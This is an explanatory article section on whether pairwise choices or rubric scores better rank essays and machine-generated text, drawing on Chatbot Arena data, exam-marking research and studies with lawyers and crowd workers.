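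Splitting ties makes sense if a tie shows that two models are about equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, of which 30–40% were ties. Ignoring ties made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, by about 1% in relative terms for Bradley-Terry and 3% for Elo. If ties contained useful information about the models, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse. Closely rated models were hardly more likely to tie than models further apart. The type of question mattered more. Ties were 37% more likely on questions that a language model judged very easy, and 35% more likely on those it judged highly objective. Highly subjective questions produced fewer ties than average, so ties may be less of a problem for stories than for factual answers.

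### How certain the ranking is

A won 7 of 10 comparisons, but might have won 5 or 9 with other readers. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the votes they have. A computer draws ten votes at random from the ten recorded, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. In about 96% of such samples, A would win between 4 and 9 comparisons, so the data are compatible with A being slightly worse than B. With 700 wins in 1,000 comparisons, A's share would be between about 67% and 73% in 95% of the samples.

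Predictions for pairs that nobody has compared are even less certain, because they combine the errors of several results. With only ten comparisons for each known pair, A's predicted 78% chance of beating C has a 95% range of about 35% to 96%.

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a whole leaderboard by resampling all the votes and refitting the model each time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, uses 1,000 such samples. Formulas can give similar margins of error more quickly, and LMArena (now Arena) replaced the bootstrap with them when it rewrote its ranking software. Education researchers often reduce the uncertainty to a single figure, scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between texts.

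Arena also turns the margins into a range of possible ranks for each model. Suppose three models score 1,510, 1,500 and 1,480, each with a margin of 8 points either way. The score ranges of the first two overlap, so either could be first or second. The third model's score range is below both, so it ranks third.

These margins account only for random variation in which votes were collected. They don't show whether the voters resemble the people who will use the models, and they are usually calculated as if every vote were independent. Bramley doubts that judgments of essays are independent, because judges remember essays from earlier comparisons.

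First place can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 2 of 57,477 votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely have this effect. Still, a lead that two votes can overturn is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

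### Why researchers ask for choices

Pairwise comparison doesn't require judges to share a scale, so they don't have to decide what a 4 means or whether an answer deserves one. Chiang and colleagues chose it because they couldn't expect tens of thousands of visitors to their site to apply a scoring guide consistently.

A judge's severity also cancels out. Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, give the example of a strict examiner who thinks two pieces of work both deserve a B and a lenient one who thinks they both deserve an A. The two examiners can still agree on which piece is better. If a strict judge's impression of every story is 10 points lower than a lenient judge's, the difference between any two stories is the same for both judges. Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978), showed that the design of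 the comparison task removes severity, whereas researchers who collect direct responses have to remove it statistically. Severity also cancels out if a judge becomes stricter over time, as long as the change affects both texts in a pair equally. But a judge who is strict only about digressions will still tend to vote against Story A.

Choices are also quick, at least for short items. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to crowd workers, with 100 workers for each task. Some workers gave numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher value. The workers who compared were faster on all seven tasks. They also made fewer errors, even after the researchers converted the other group's numbers into choices. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17%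 for direct choices and 46% for choices derived from numbers. This suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

The task closest to judging writing was rating advertising taglines, where pairwise comparison had a much smaller advantage. Workers who compared taglines disagreed with one another 29% of the time, against 31% for those who scored them, and took 251 seconds instead of 342. Taglines take only a moment to read, whereas reading takes up most of the time spent judging essays or stories. Bramley describes pairwise comparison as tedious and time-consuming for exam judges.

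A choice also gives less information than a score, since it shows only which text is better. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparison is worthwhile when it produces few enough errors to make up for this. They recommend checking this on a few items whose true values are known, which is impossible for stories.

### What the choices leave out

A ranking from pairwise choices shows which texts are better than others, but not whether any of them are good. Adding 100 points to every Bradley-Terry score changes none of the model's predictions, so researchers can choose any average. *What Wins a Vote?* sets it at 1,000. One story will come first even if every story in the pool is bad. Votes for "both are bad" could reveal this, but the scores don't. Bramley and Oates suggest including some work from earlier exams so that the new scale lines up with the old one. That makes results comparable over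 time, but somebody still has to decide which score is good enough. The main machine translation competition used relative rankings until 2016, when it tried direct scoring and got much the same ranking of systems. According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, one attraction of direct scoring was that it also gave an absolute measure of quality.

A vote doesn't include a reason. If Story B's author asks why it lost, the researchers can only say that more readers preferred Story A. Bramley and Oates worry that this moves exams towards a "black box", when schools and parents increasingly want detailed feedback and exam boards must be able to defend a grade if someone challenges it.

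A vote does not show how much better the winner was. Thurstone's law turns shares of choices into distances, but those distances measure how consistently people prefer one text to another rather than how strongly. If two copies of a story were identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in the first line of one, nearly every reader would choose the clean copy, so the law would place the two far apart, although the mistake hardly affects anyone's enjoyment. Two very different stories that divide readers evenly would get a distance of zero, even if every reader had a strong preference.

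The same limitation affects how judges' votes combine. In the earlier example of two judges scoring out of 100, a mild preference for Story Y outweighed a strong one for Story X. If the judges vote instead, the two preferences cancel, so the mild one still counts as much as the strong one.

### Narrow wins and bad failures

Because a vote ignores the size of the difference, a system that usually wins narrowly but sometimes fails badly can rank first. Suppose two systems each write a story for the same ten prompts, and a reader privately values each story on a scale from 0 to 100:

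| | Value on eight prompts | Value on the other two | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 72 | 5 | 58.6 | 8 of 10 |
| System Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 2 of 10 |

X wins 80% of the comparisons, which puts it about 241 points ahead on the Elo scale, even though its stories are worth 11.4 points less on average than Y's and two of them are nearly worthless. The votes would have been exactly the same if those two stories had been worth 69 instead of 5. Adding opponents wouldn't necessarily expose the problem. If a third system always wrote stories worth 68, X would win 16 of its 20 comparisons and Y would win 12, so X would still come first.

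Whether X deserves first place depends on what the reader wants. Someone who generates several stories and keeps the best may not mind X's failures, but a publisher that sends every story to customers probably would. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that there is no standard way to turn preferences between individual texts into a preference between the systems that wrote them, because one reader may care about the share of wins and another about the worst result.

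Their alternative is to let readers make that judgement. Each reader sees several texts from both systems, then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that one system writes better than the other. They tested this with 90 crowd workers, who each read five stories from each of four sizes of GPT-3 and five stories by people. The method produced all five results that the researchers expected, while 5-point ratings produced two. Those expectations rested partly on the assumption that larger models write better stories, and the experiment didn't include ordinary pairwise comparison of texts. The method also can't show how much better a system is, and a reader who sees only five stories from a system may never see a rare failure.

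## What decades of essay marking show

Exam researchers have used pairwise comparison since the 1990s, long before it was tried on machine-written text. In England, where much of this work comes from, examiners normally score essays against a mark scheme, a rubric with a range of marks for each level of quality. From the early 2000s, some researchers argued that exam boards should replace marking with pairwise comparison, which they called comparative judgement. Others tested this by having examiners judge the same essays both ways. These researchers could also check each method against the students' results in other exams, which people who study machine-written stories can rarely do.

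All the essays are by students, so some findings may not carry over to language models. Students sitting the same exam can include some who struggle to write a sentence and others who write well, whereas two good models are usually both fluent and may differ mainly in matters of taste. Most of the judges were teachers or examiners with similar training, not crowd workers. Exam boards also need to rank individual essays, while developers mostly want to rank models and can average over many texts to do it.

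### How closely the two orderings match

Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, had judges compare argumentative essays by American high school students on two topics. The comparison scores had a reliability of about 0.89 and a correlation of about 0.66 with rubric scores. Heldsinger and Humphry's studies of narrative, descriptive and argumentative writing found reliabilities above 0.95 and correlations of 0.90 or more. Both sets of figures come from the literature review in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* (CJ is comparative judgement and L2 is second language). If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.66 means that the two methods put about 73% of essay pairs in the same order, and 0.90 means about 86%.

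Much of the difference between such results may come from random error. Even if two methods measure the same quality, error limits the correlation between them to about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If comparison has a reliability of 0.89, the limit is 0.73 when the rubric scores have a reliability of 0.60, and 0.92 when they have a reliability of 0.95. A correlation of 0.66 could therefore result from unreliable rubric scores alone. Steedle and Ferrara's interpretation is consistent with this, since they found that the two methods matched about as well as two professional scorers would be expected to match each other.

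For the same reason, markers usually agree closely on biology papers and much less on long essays. *Marking reliability studies 2017*, by Holmes, Black and Morin, lists earlier correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 for whole biology papers, but 0.63 for a geography essay and 0.54 for papers on English literature.

The correlation is also higher when the essays vary widely in quality, because either method can tell a very good essay from a very bad one. Heldsinger and Humphry's early work used creative writing by young children, whose abilities may have varied more than those of Steedle and Ferrara's high school students. Language models that write about equally well would be a harder case than either group of students.

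Who does the scoring also matters. Sims and colleagues had the same people compare and score 60 essays by learners of English, and the two sets of results had a correlation above 0.90. Şahin compared 35 essays that already had rubric scores and found a correlation of 0.51. Judges who do both tasks bring the same tastes to each, so a high correlation in that design partly reflects how consistent each judge is.

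### What the reliability figure means

The usual statistic for comparison is scale separation reliability. Each Bradley-Terry score has a standard error, an estimate of how far off it might be, and the statistic removes this error from the spread of the scores:

scale separation reliability = (variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores.

If the variance is 2.0 and the average squared error is 0.4, the result is 0.80, so 80% of the spread reflects real differences between essays as these judges see them. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) cites an overview of 16 exercises in which the figure ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than is typical for rubric scoring of essays.

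That contrast is misleading when the rubric figure is the agreement between two markers. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, repeatedly split the judges in 26 comparison exercises into two groups and ranked the texts separately from each group's choices. The reliability statistic for one group was close to the correlation between the two groups' scores. A figure of 0.80 therefore predicts how well two groups' pooled verdicts would match, and pooled verdicts agree better than individual judges do. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reached a similar view from 101 data sets. They recommend requiring at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7, and found that ten comparisons per text are generally enough.

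Some of the highest reliability figures come from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to pair essays that seem close in quality. This is meant to save work, like the rule for choosing pairs that Chiang and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, but it can also inflate the reliability figure. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins. An essay that wins its first tosses is then paired with other early winners, and if it wins again, its score rises further because its opponent seemed strong. Early losers are also paired with each other, and the scores of those that lose again fall further. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts much of that spread as real differences in quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that random data can produce reliability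 values above 0.8.

The same thing happened with real essays. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) got a reliability of 0.97 from adaptive pairing, but it fell to 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate exercise with random pairs had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scores correlated slightly better with the marks the principal examiner (the senior examiner for the exam paper) gave the same essays and other essays by the same students.

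According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), this problem led the comparison software company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme.

### Ofqual's test of ranking against marking

Holmes and colleagues, at the English exams regulator Ofqual, avoided this problem by using random pairs. They took 60 student answers to each of three history questions and recruited 12 to 15 examiners per question. Each examiner made 60 online comparisons and also arranged all 60 answers in a single order on paper, with six or seven example answers as fixed reference points. For both tasks, the examiners worked from a diagram of what makes a good historical answer, and the researchers told them to disregard the mark scheme. Teams of six to eight examiners, some of whom took part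 in both studies, had already marked the answers in the usual way.

The paper ranking is the more direct test of whether comparing makes an individual more consistent, because each examiner produced a complete order alone. Comparing made almost no difference. The correlation between two examiners' orders averaged 0.52, against 0.53 between two markers. The average correlation with the principal examiner's order was 0.59 for ranking and 0.57 for marking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ranking may have been at some disadvantage, since most of the rankers were new to the paper and had only a day's training with the diagram.

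Scale separation reliability for the online comparisons was 0.87 or 0.88 on each question, compared with 0.53 for the markers. Pooling could account for the whole gap, because the comparison figure combines roughly 25 judgements of each answer. The Spearman-Brown formula, the standard formula for the effect of pooling markers, predicts that if markers agree at 0.53, the average marks of two separate teams of seven would correlate at about 0.89.

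The pooled rank orders from comparison and marking were also similar, correlating at 0.84 to 0.86 on the three questions, even though one group used the diagram and the other the mark scheme. All three methods predicted the students' marks on a second history paper about equally well, with average correlations of 0.56 to 0.58.

Comparison did show some promise for saving time. Holmes and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of the comparisons for one question to find how few were needed. About four comparisons per answer predicted results on the second paper as well as one marker did, and five did as well as two markers. Each comparison took five minutes and covered two answers, so five comparisons per answer took 12.5 minutes, against an estimated 30 for double marking. However, the researchers hadn't timed the marking and assumed it took about as long as the paper ranking. With so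 few comparisons the statistical model was also close to failing, so an exam board would need to collect more to be safe.

### Turning marks into comparisons

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tried to separate the effect of comparing essays from the effect of the number of judgements. They used 150 English essays of about 500 words each, written by students taking their GCSE exams at around 16. Sixteen examiners had compared the essays in random pairs, with an average of 13.4 judgements per essay, and 17 other examiners had each marked all 150.

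Benton and Gallacher then used marks to simulate the comparison exercise. If the tenth judge had compared essays 108 and 20, they counted whichever essay the tenth marker had scored higher as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They did this for every pair and ran the results through the same statistical model. The simulated exercise had the same pairs and the same number of judgements as the real one, but its winners came from marks instead of direct comparisons between essays.

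To decide which scores were better, they checked how well each set predicted the students' results on two other assessments: an English language task done in school and the whole English literature qualification. They didn't use reliability because marks and comparison scores are on different scales.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with language task | Correlation with literature results |
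|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One marker, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two markers | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two markers, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 markers | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The adjusted rows correct for each marker's severity and spread of scores. This correction alone closed a third to a half of the gap between one marker and the real comparisons. The rebuilt comparisons did as well as the real ones, or slightly better. Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparative judgement is a form of multiple marking with a very simple mark scheme and "fancy statistics", and that its strength comes from the number of judgements and how the model combines them.

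The results are less precise than the table suggests. They rest on about 125 students, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance. The rebuilt comparisons also took much more work than the real ones. The researchers roughly estimated that a marker spent seven minutes on one essay, while a judge spent three and a half minutes on two. Real comparisons therefore gave equally good results in a quarter of the time. Comparison still wasn't the quickest option, because two adjusted marks did at least as well in 14 minutes.

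Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, took published comparison studies and replaced the statistical model's output with raw scores. Reliability and validity suffered in only about a fifth of cases. This suggests that the statistics often matter less than the number of judgements, at least for comparison, where judges' severity has already cancelled out.

### What each method costs

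If the benefit comes mostly from having more judgements, a quicker kind of marking should provide it too. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested one such method, levels-only marking, in which the examiner picks a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without deciding on an exact mark within the level. They tested it alongside pairwise comparison and the ranking of essays in packs of ten, using 15 GCSE examiners and a separate set of 150 essays for each method. The software recorded how long the marking took, and they checked the results against each student's mark on a similar essay in another exam.

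| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Pairwise comparison | 18.7 | 568 | 0.74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 packs | 153 | 0.58 |
| Packs of ten | 7.5 packs | 381 | 0.64 |

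One levels-only mark predicted the other essay's mark about as well as one full mark did, in roughly a third of the time. Three levels-only marks predicted it as well as ten comparisons, in about half the time. Each method was tested on different essays, so the differences between the three new methods weren't statistically significant. The essays used for packs of ten were also somewhat harder to predict from. But three or more levels-only marks predicted significantly better than one full mark, as did pairwise comparison with all its judgements. The times exclude training, which comparison may reduce.

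The time per decision understates how long comparison takes, because each essay needs several comparisons. Steedle and Ferrara's judges took 94 seconds for a comparison and 119 for a rubric score, but reaching a reliability of 0.80 took about nine comparisons per essay. Since each comparison covers two essays, that comes to about seven minutes per essay, or the time for three or four rubric scores.

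### What examiners thought of comparing

*Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering* (Walland, 2022) reports what the 15 examiners said about the work in interviews and questionnaires. Most found pairwise comparison easier and more enjoyable than marking. One called it "liberating" to rely on professional judgement instead of an overly complex mark scheme. Several liked that no student's result depended on them alone, though one wondered whether sharing the responsibility would make people careless.

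Others distrusted how quickly they decided. One examiner could often decide after a paragraph or two and seldom read a whole essay, which went against years of practice. When the examiner went back over some pairs more slowly, the decisions were the same. Another felt that a good essay got no credit if it was paired with a slightly better one. Several missed being able to write comments, and one doubted that a parent would accept "a gut feeling" as the explanation for a child's result. Ranking ten essays at once was less popular than comparing pairs, partly because examiners had to keep so much in mind.

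Some examiners, unsure of their instincts, went back to the mark scheme or used a scale of their own to decide between two essays. Walland regards this as a problem because it makes the method slower and less holistic. It also means that in some of the recorded comparisons, examiners quickly scored each essay and then compared the scores.

### Whether comparing helps in itself

Supporters of comparative judgement often say that people are better at comparing things than at judging them in isolation. They usually cite Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming, who argued that every judgement is a comparison with something. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* finds that these sources support the claim less than they appear to. Thurstone worked with things people can take in almost at once, such as handwriting samples and short statements. Laming thought people were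 better at comparing, but not that they were good at it. With long essays, a judge has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up measuring both against a standard of their own.

In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) tested whether examiners judge better by comparing papers than by marking them, looking at individual decisions without pooling them. Gill used 20 datasets in which examiners had compared students' exam papers in pairs or ranked them in small packs. For each pair of papers, Gill checked whether the examiner's preference or the original marks better matched the two students' results in the rest of the qualification. Marks did better in 16 of the 20 sets. On one set of English language papers, the correlation was 0.66 for marks and 0.57 for direct comparison. The sets overlap, so they aren't 20 independent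 tests, and three of the four exceptions involved the same geography paper. Still, the results count against the claim that comparing is the better way to judge.

One objection is that the students' other results also came from marking, which may reward the same skills as the original marks and miss others that examiners notice when they compare. Gill accepts this as a possible explanation. Walland and Benton report that when a follow-up to their study scored the outside essay by comparison instead of marking, comparison predicted it no better than before. That weakens the objection for English essays but leaves it open for other subjects.

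In the four sets where each paper had many comparisons, the combined scores also failed to beat the original marks except in sociology, where they led by 0.67 to 0.66. Gill points out that this second test is less fair, because a mark records how good a paper was as well as which of two papers was better.

The essay research therefore supports the view that comparison works mainly because it collects many quick judgements, and that several quick marks can achieve the same result. But this evidence comes from trained examiners with a detailed mark scheme. In an earlier study by Gill and Bramley, examiners without a mark scheme relied on their own idea of each grade, and they were better at comparing work than at grading it. Gill suggests this is because a mark scheme gives markers something fixed to compare an essay with. A crowd worker who rates a story from 1 to 5 with no rubric lacks that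 reference point, so comparing may well help that worker more than it helped the examiners who had a mark scheme.

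## What happens when generated texts are judged both ways

Far fewer researchers have had people judge machine-generated text by both methods. The best-known studies cover legal work, everyday requests to a chatbot, and short stories. All of them report a large difference between the methods, but its size depends heavily on how the researchers measured it.

### Lawyers and three levels of legal work

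Yang and colleagues ran the most recent of these experiments, and the only one with full rubrics. Their 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by the legal software company Harvey and included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for prospective jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three quality levels. Between levels, the researchers changed only the ratings given to six qualities in the instructions (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance), setting all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

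The quality levels were meant to be fairly hard to tell apart, because a test that every judge passes by comparing answers would reveal little. When GPT-5.4 compared neighbouring levels, it preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one 69% of the time, and the "good" answer to the "intermediate" one 67% of the time. Some other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, produced up to 90% agreement with the intended order.

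The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They worked through the tasks in random order and alternated between methods. On one task, a lawyer scored an answer from each level against the task's checklist. On the next, the lawyer saw three such answers in pairs and picked the better of each pair, with no ties allowed. The experiment tests how closely each method reproduces the intended order across many lawyers. It can't show one person reversing a preference, as the reader of the two dentist stories did, because no lawyer judged the same task both ways.

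| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single verdicts that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

In the middle row, the rubric's "verdict" is whichever of the two answers had the higher total, with a tie counting as half. The gap in that row has a 95% interval of 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

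Pairwise comparison saved time partly because there were only three answers, which form only three pairs. In a larger set, ten comparisons per text would take about 9.6 minutes per text at this speed, enough time for two rubric scores.

### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

Going by the rank correlations, comparison appears to work almost perfectly and rubric scoring hardly at all. Going by the single verdicts from the same judgements, lawyers appear to be right two times in three when they compare texts and slightly more often than chance when they score them.

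Pooling accounts for most of the difference. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, a majority will favour it about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, a majority will favour it only about 64% of the time. The actual results were close to this, with the pooled comparisons putting two levels in the intended order in 91% of cases and the average rubric scores in 57%. Pooling therefore widened the gap from 13 points between single verdicts to 34 points.

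The rank correlation widens the gap further. With three levels and no ties, Spearman's rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking cuts it from 1 to 0.5. A method that orders pairs correctly 57% of the time is close to random ordering, for which the average correlation is zero.

Yang and colleagues point out that with enough lawyers the correlation for comparison would approach 1, even if no individual lawyer got any better, provided that their judgements were independent and more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. Rubric averages also become more stable as more lawyers contribute, but they converge on whatever ranking the rubric's criteria produce. The 0.908 correlation therefore applies to a large panel. A law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts should expect something closer to the 66.9%.

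The lawyers who compared answers also often disagreed with one another. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices in 66.2% of cases, and two lawyers chosen at random favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. These figures can't show which method is more reliable, because lawyers mostly saw different versions of the answers. In only three comparisons did more than one lawyer judge exactly the same pair of texts.

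### Why the rubrics missed the intended order

Most criteria did not separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared "excellent" with "intermediate" answers, the "excellent" one earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time, the same number 75.4% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Excluding ties, the "excellent" answer scored higher only about 57% of the time.

The scores weren't bunched at the top, so better work could still have earned more points. Penalties didn't explain the human results either, since removing them raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by only a few percentage points. Penalties mattered more when GPT-5.4 did the scoring. Its "excellent" answers earned more points than its "intermediate" ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average) but also lost more (3.0 against 1.9), so their totals were slightly lower on average.

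One explanation is that the rubrics overlooked the qualities that made the higher levels better. In a check of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, 80% concerned one of the six qualities in the writing instructions, but mostly completeness. A memo that covered the same points with more insight might not have scored higher. Another explanation is that the "excellent" setting added material the task didn't need. If an "intermediate" memo already contained everything the client had asked for, the intended order was wrong and giving both memos the same score was reasonable.

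The results by lawyers' experience give some reason to doubt that order. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher level in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more chose it in 55.7%. If the levels differed mainly in legal quality, the most experienced lawyers should have chosen the higher level at least as often. But only seven lawyers were in that group, so the pattern may be due to chance.

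All eight AI judges matched the intended order better when they compared texts than when they scored them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did, but its rubric totals favoured that level only 46.5% of the time. It may be more perceptive than the lawyers, or it may be detecting stylistic traces of the "excellent" instruction.

The design also made all six qualities rise and fall together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. When the researchers mixed the qualities, GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing than by scoring (58% to 45%), but lawyers didn't repeat that test. The results also depend on one set of rubrics for commercial work in the United States, and a different set might have recovered the order better.

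### How much of the preference was for length

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, and a typical "excellent" answer was twice as long as the "intermediate" one. The lawyers weren't simply picking the longer text, which would have scored 99.3% rather than their 66.9%. Their preference for the higher level was also about as strong in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps (64.0%) as in the quarter with the largest (65.7%).

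Yang and colleagues then reversed the difference in length. They kept each "excellent" answer but had Claude rewrite the weaker one at the same quality setting, making it longer than the "excellent" answer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs. They had chosen the "excellent" answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in 43.7% of the new ones.

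To estimate the part that length played, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. Call the effect of length L and the effect of everything else Q, both in percentage points. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%.

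If length were balanced, the "excellent" answer would win about 57% of the time. That is not far above the 54.2% from rubric scoring, although the follow-up used a different mix of pairs and collected no rubric scores. Comparison may still have some advantage over these rubrics when answers are equally long, but the advantage is probably much smaller than the headline result suggests.

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out. The rewritten answers may likewise have gained useful analysis as they got longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the added content.

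### Crowd workers who rated and crowd workers who chose

The claim that ratings and choices contradict each other most of the time often comes from an older experiment. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgements of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot of that year. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw them in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". Both groups were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, but the points between the ends of the rating scale had no descriptions, so the scores were close to bare ratings.

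Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the verdicts of three. They then turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. The results matched the direct choices in 40.6% of the pairs, which they describe as an inconsistency of about 60%. Their full results allow a finer breakdown:

| Ratings and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer ahead under both | 27.3% |
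| Tie under both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, clear winner in the choices | 27.5% |
| Clear winner in the ratings, tie in the choices | 17.5% |
| Different winners (reversal) | 14.2% |

In most of the inconsistent pairs, only one method produced a tie. These made up 45% of all pairs, while reversals, in which the two methods produced opposite winners, made up 14%. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time.

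A tie and a reversal call for different responses. When two answers get the same rating and workers then prefer one of them, the workers may have noticed a difference too small for the scale to show. Rounding makes such ties common, since averages of 4.7 and 5.3 both become a 5. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, which left even less room to separate the answers. A reversal is more troubling because which answer a developer keeps would depend on whether they relied on ratings or choices.

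Agreement was still weak. Given how often each outcome occurred under each method, about 33% of the pairs would have matched by chance, so the 40.6% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.11. Kappa is about 0.32 for the pairs that had a winner under both methods.

### Changing the method or changing the judge

Different people did the rating and the choosing, so some of the mismatch would have occurred even if both groups had used the same method. Bansal and colleagues measured how often a fourth worker's choice matched the majority choice of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45%), so switching methods changed the verdict about as often as switching judges did.

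This comparison probably understates the effect of the method. The 62.7% measures agreement between one worker and a panel of three, while the 63.1% measures agreement between two panels of three. Pooled verdicts vary less, so two panels using the same method should have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much more, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the method.

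Another test also makes the difference between scoring and choosing look less important. Bansal and colleagues showed workers two answers together and had them rate each from 1 to 7. When they turned these ratings into preferences and compared them with the original one-at-a-time ratings, 58% of the pairs didn't match. That mismatch was about as large as the one between scores and choices, even though workers gave scores both times. The researchers think people notice different qualities when they see two answers side by side. Ordinary disagreement between workers could produce the same figure, and ruling that out would take a second round of one-at-a-time ratings on the same answers.

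GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, replaced the workers in another test, so the same judge used both methods. Its ratings and choices matched in 42% of about 42,000 comparisons and favored opposite answers in 8.9%. The researchers asked for each choice twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two choices differed. That happened in 47% of the comparisons, so much of the mismatch reflects sensitivity to order.

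Reversals were more common when the answers were close in quality. The human ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points in the reversed pairs, compared with 1.58 points when both methods favoured the same answer. The four workers who chose between the answers also agreed less often when the ratings and choices didn't match.

In some cases, though, the two groups seem to have been judging different things. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words involving two people and the word "peeling". The first answer asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second told a rambling story about a knife, an orange and a sip of juice, and ended by giving away the answer. The raters checked the answers against the instructions and gave the first 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three workers who chose between them preferred the second, one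 because the first was "kind of boring in comparison". In another case described by Bansal and colleagues, the raters favoured the denser answer, while the workers choosing between the answers favoured the more accurate one. The examples don't show that either method consistently rewards a particular quality.

### Models trained on one kind of judgement

Developers also use ratings and choices to train models, and Bansal and colleagues tested whether the type of feedback used affects later evaluations. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate and compare a large set of answers, then trained one scoring model on the ratings and another on the choices. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers took the answer that each scoring model scored highest. Crowd workers then judged these answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, using both ratings and choices.

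| Gain in win rate over an unselected Alpaca answer | Picks of the ratings-trained model | Picks of the choice-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Workers choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Workers rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each method favoured the model trained on its own kind of judgement, but the 0.7-point lead in the bottom row is much too small to trust with 553 instructions. The human evidence therefore shows only that the advantage of training on choices largely disappeared when workers gave ratings.

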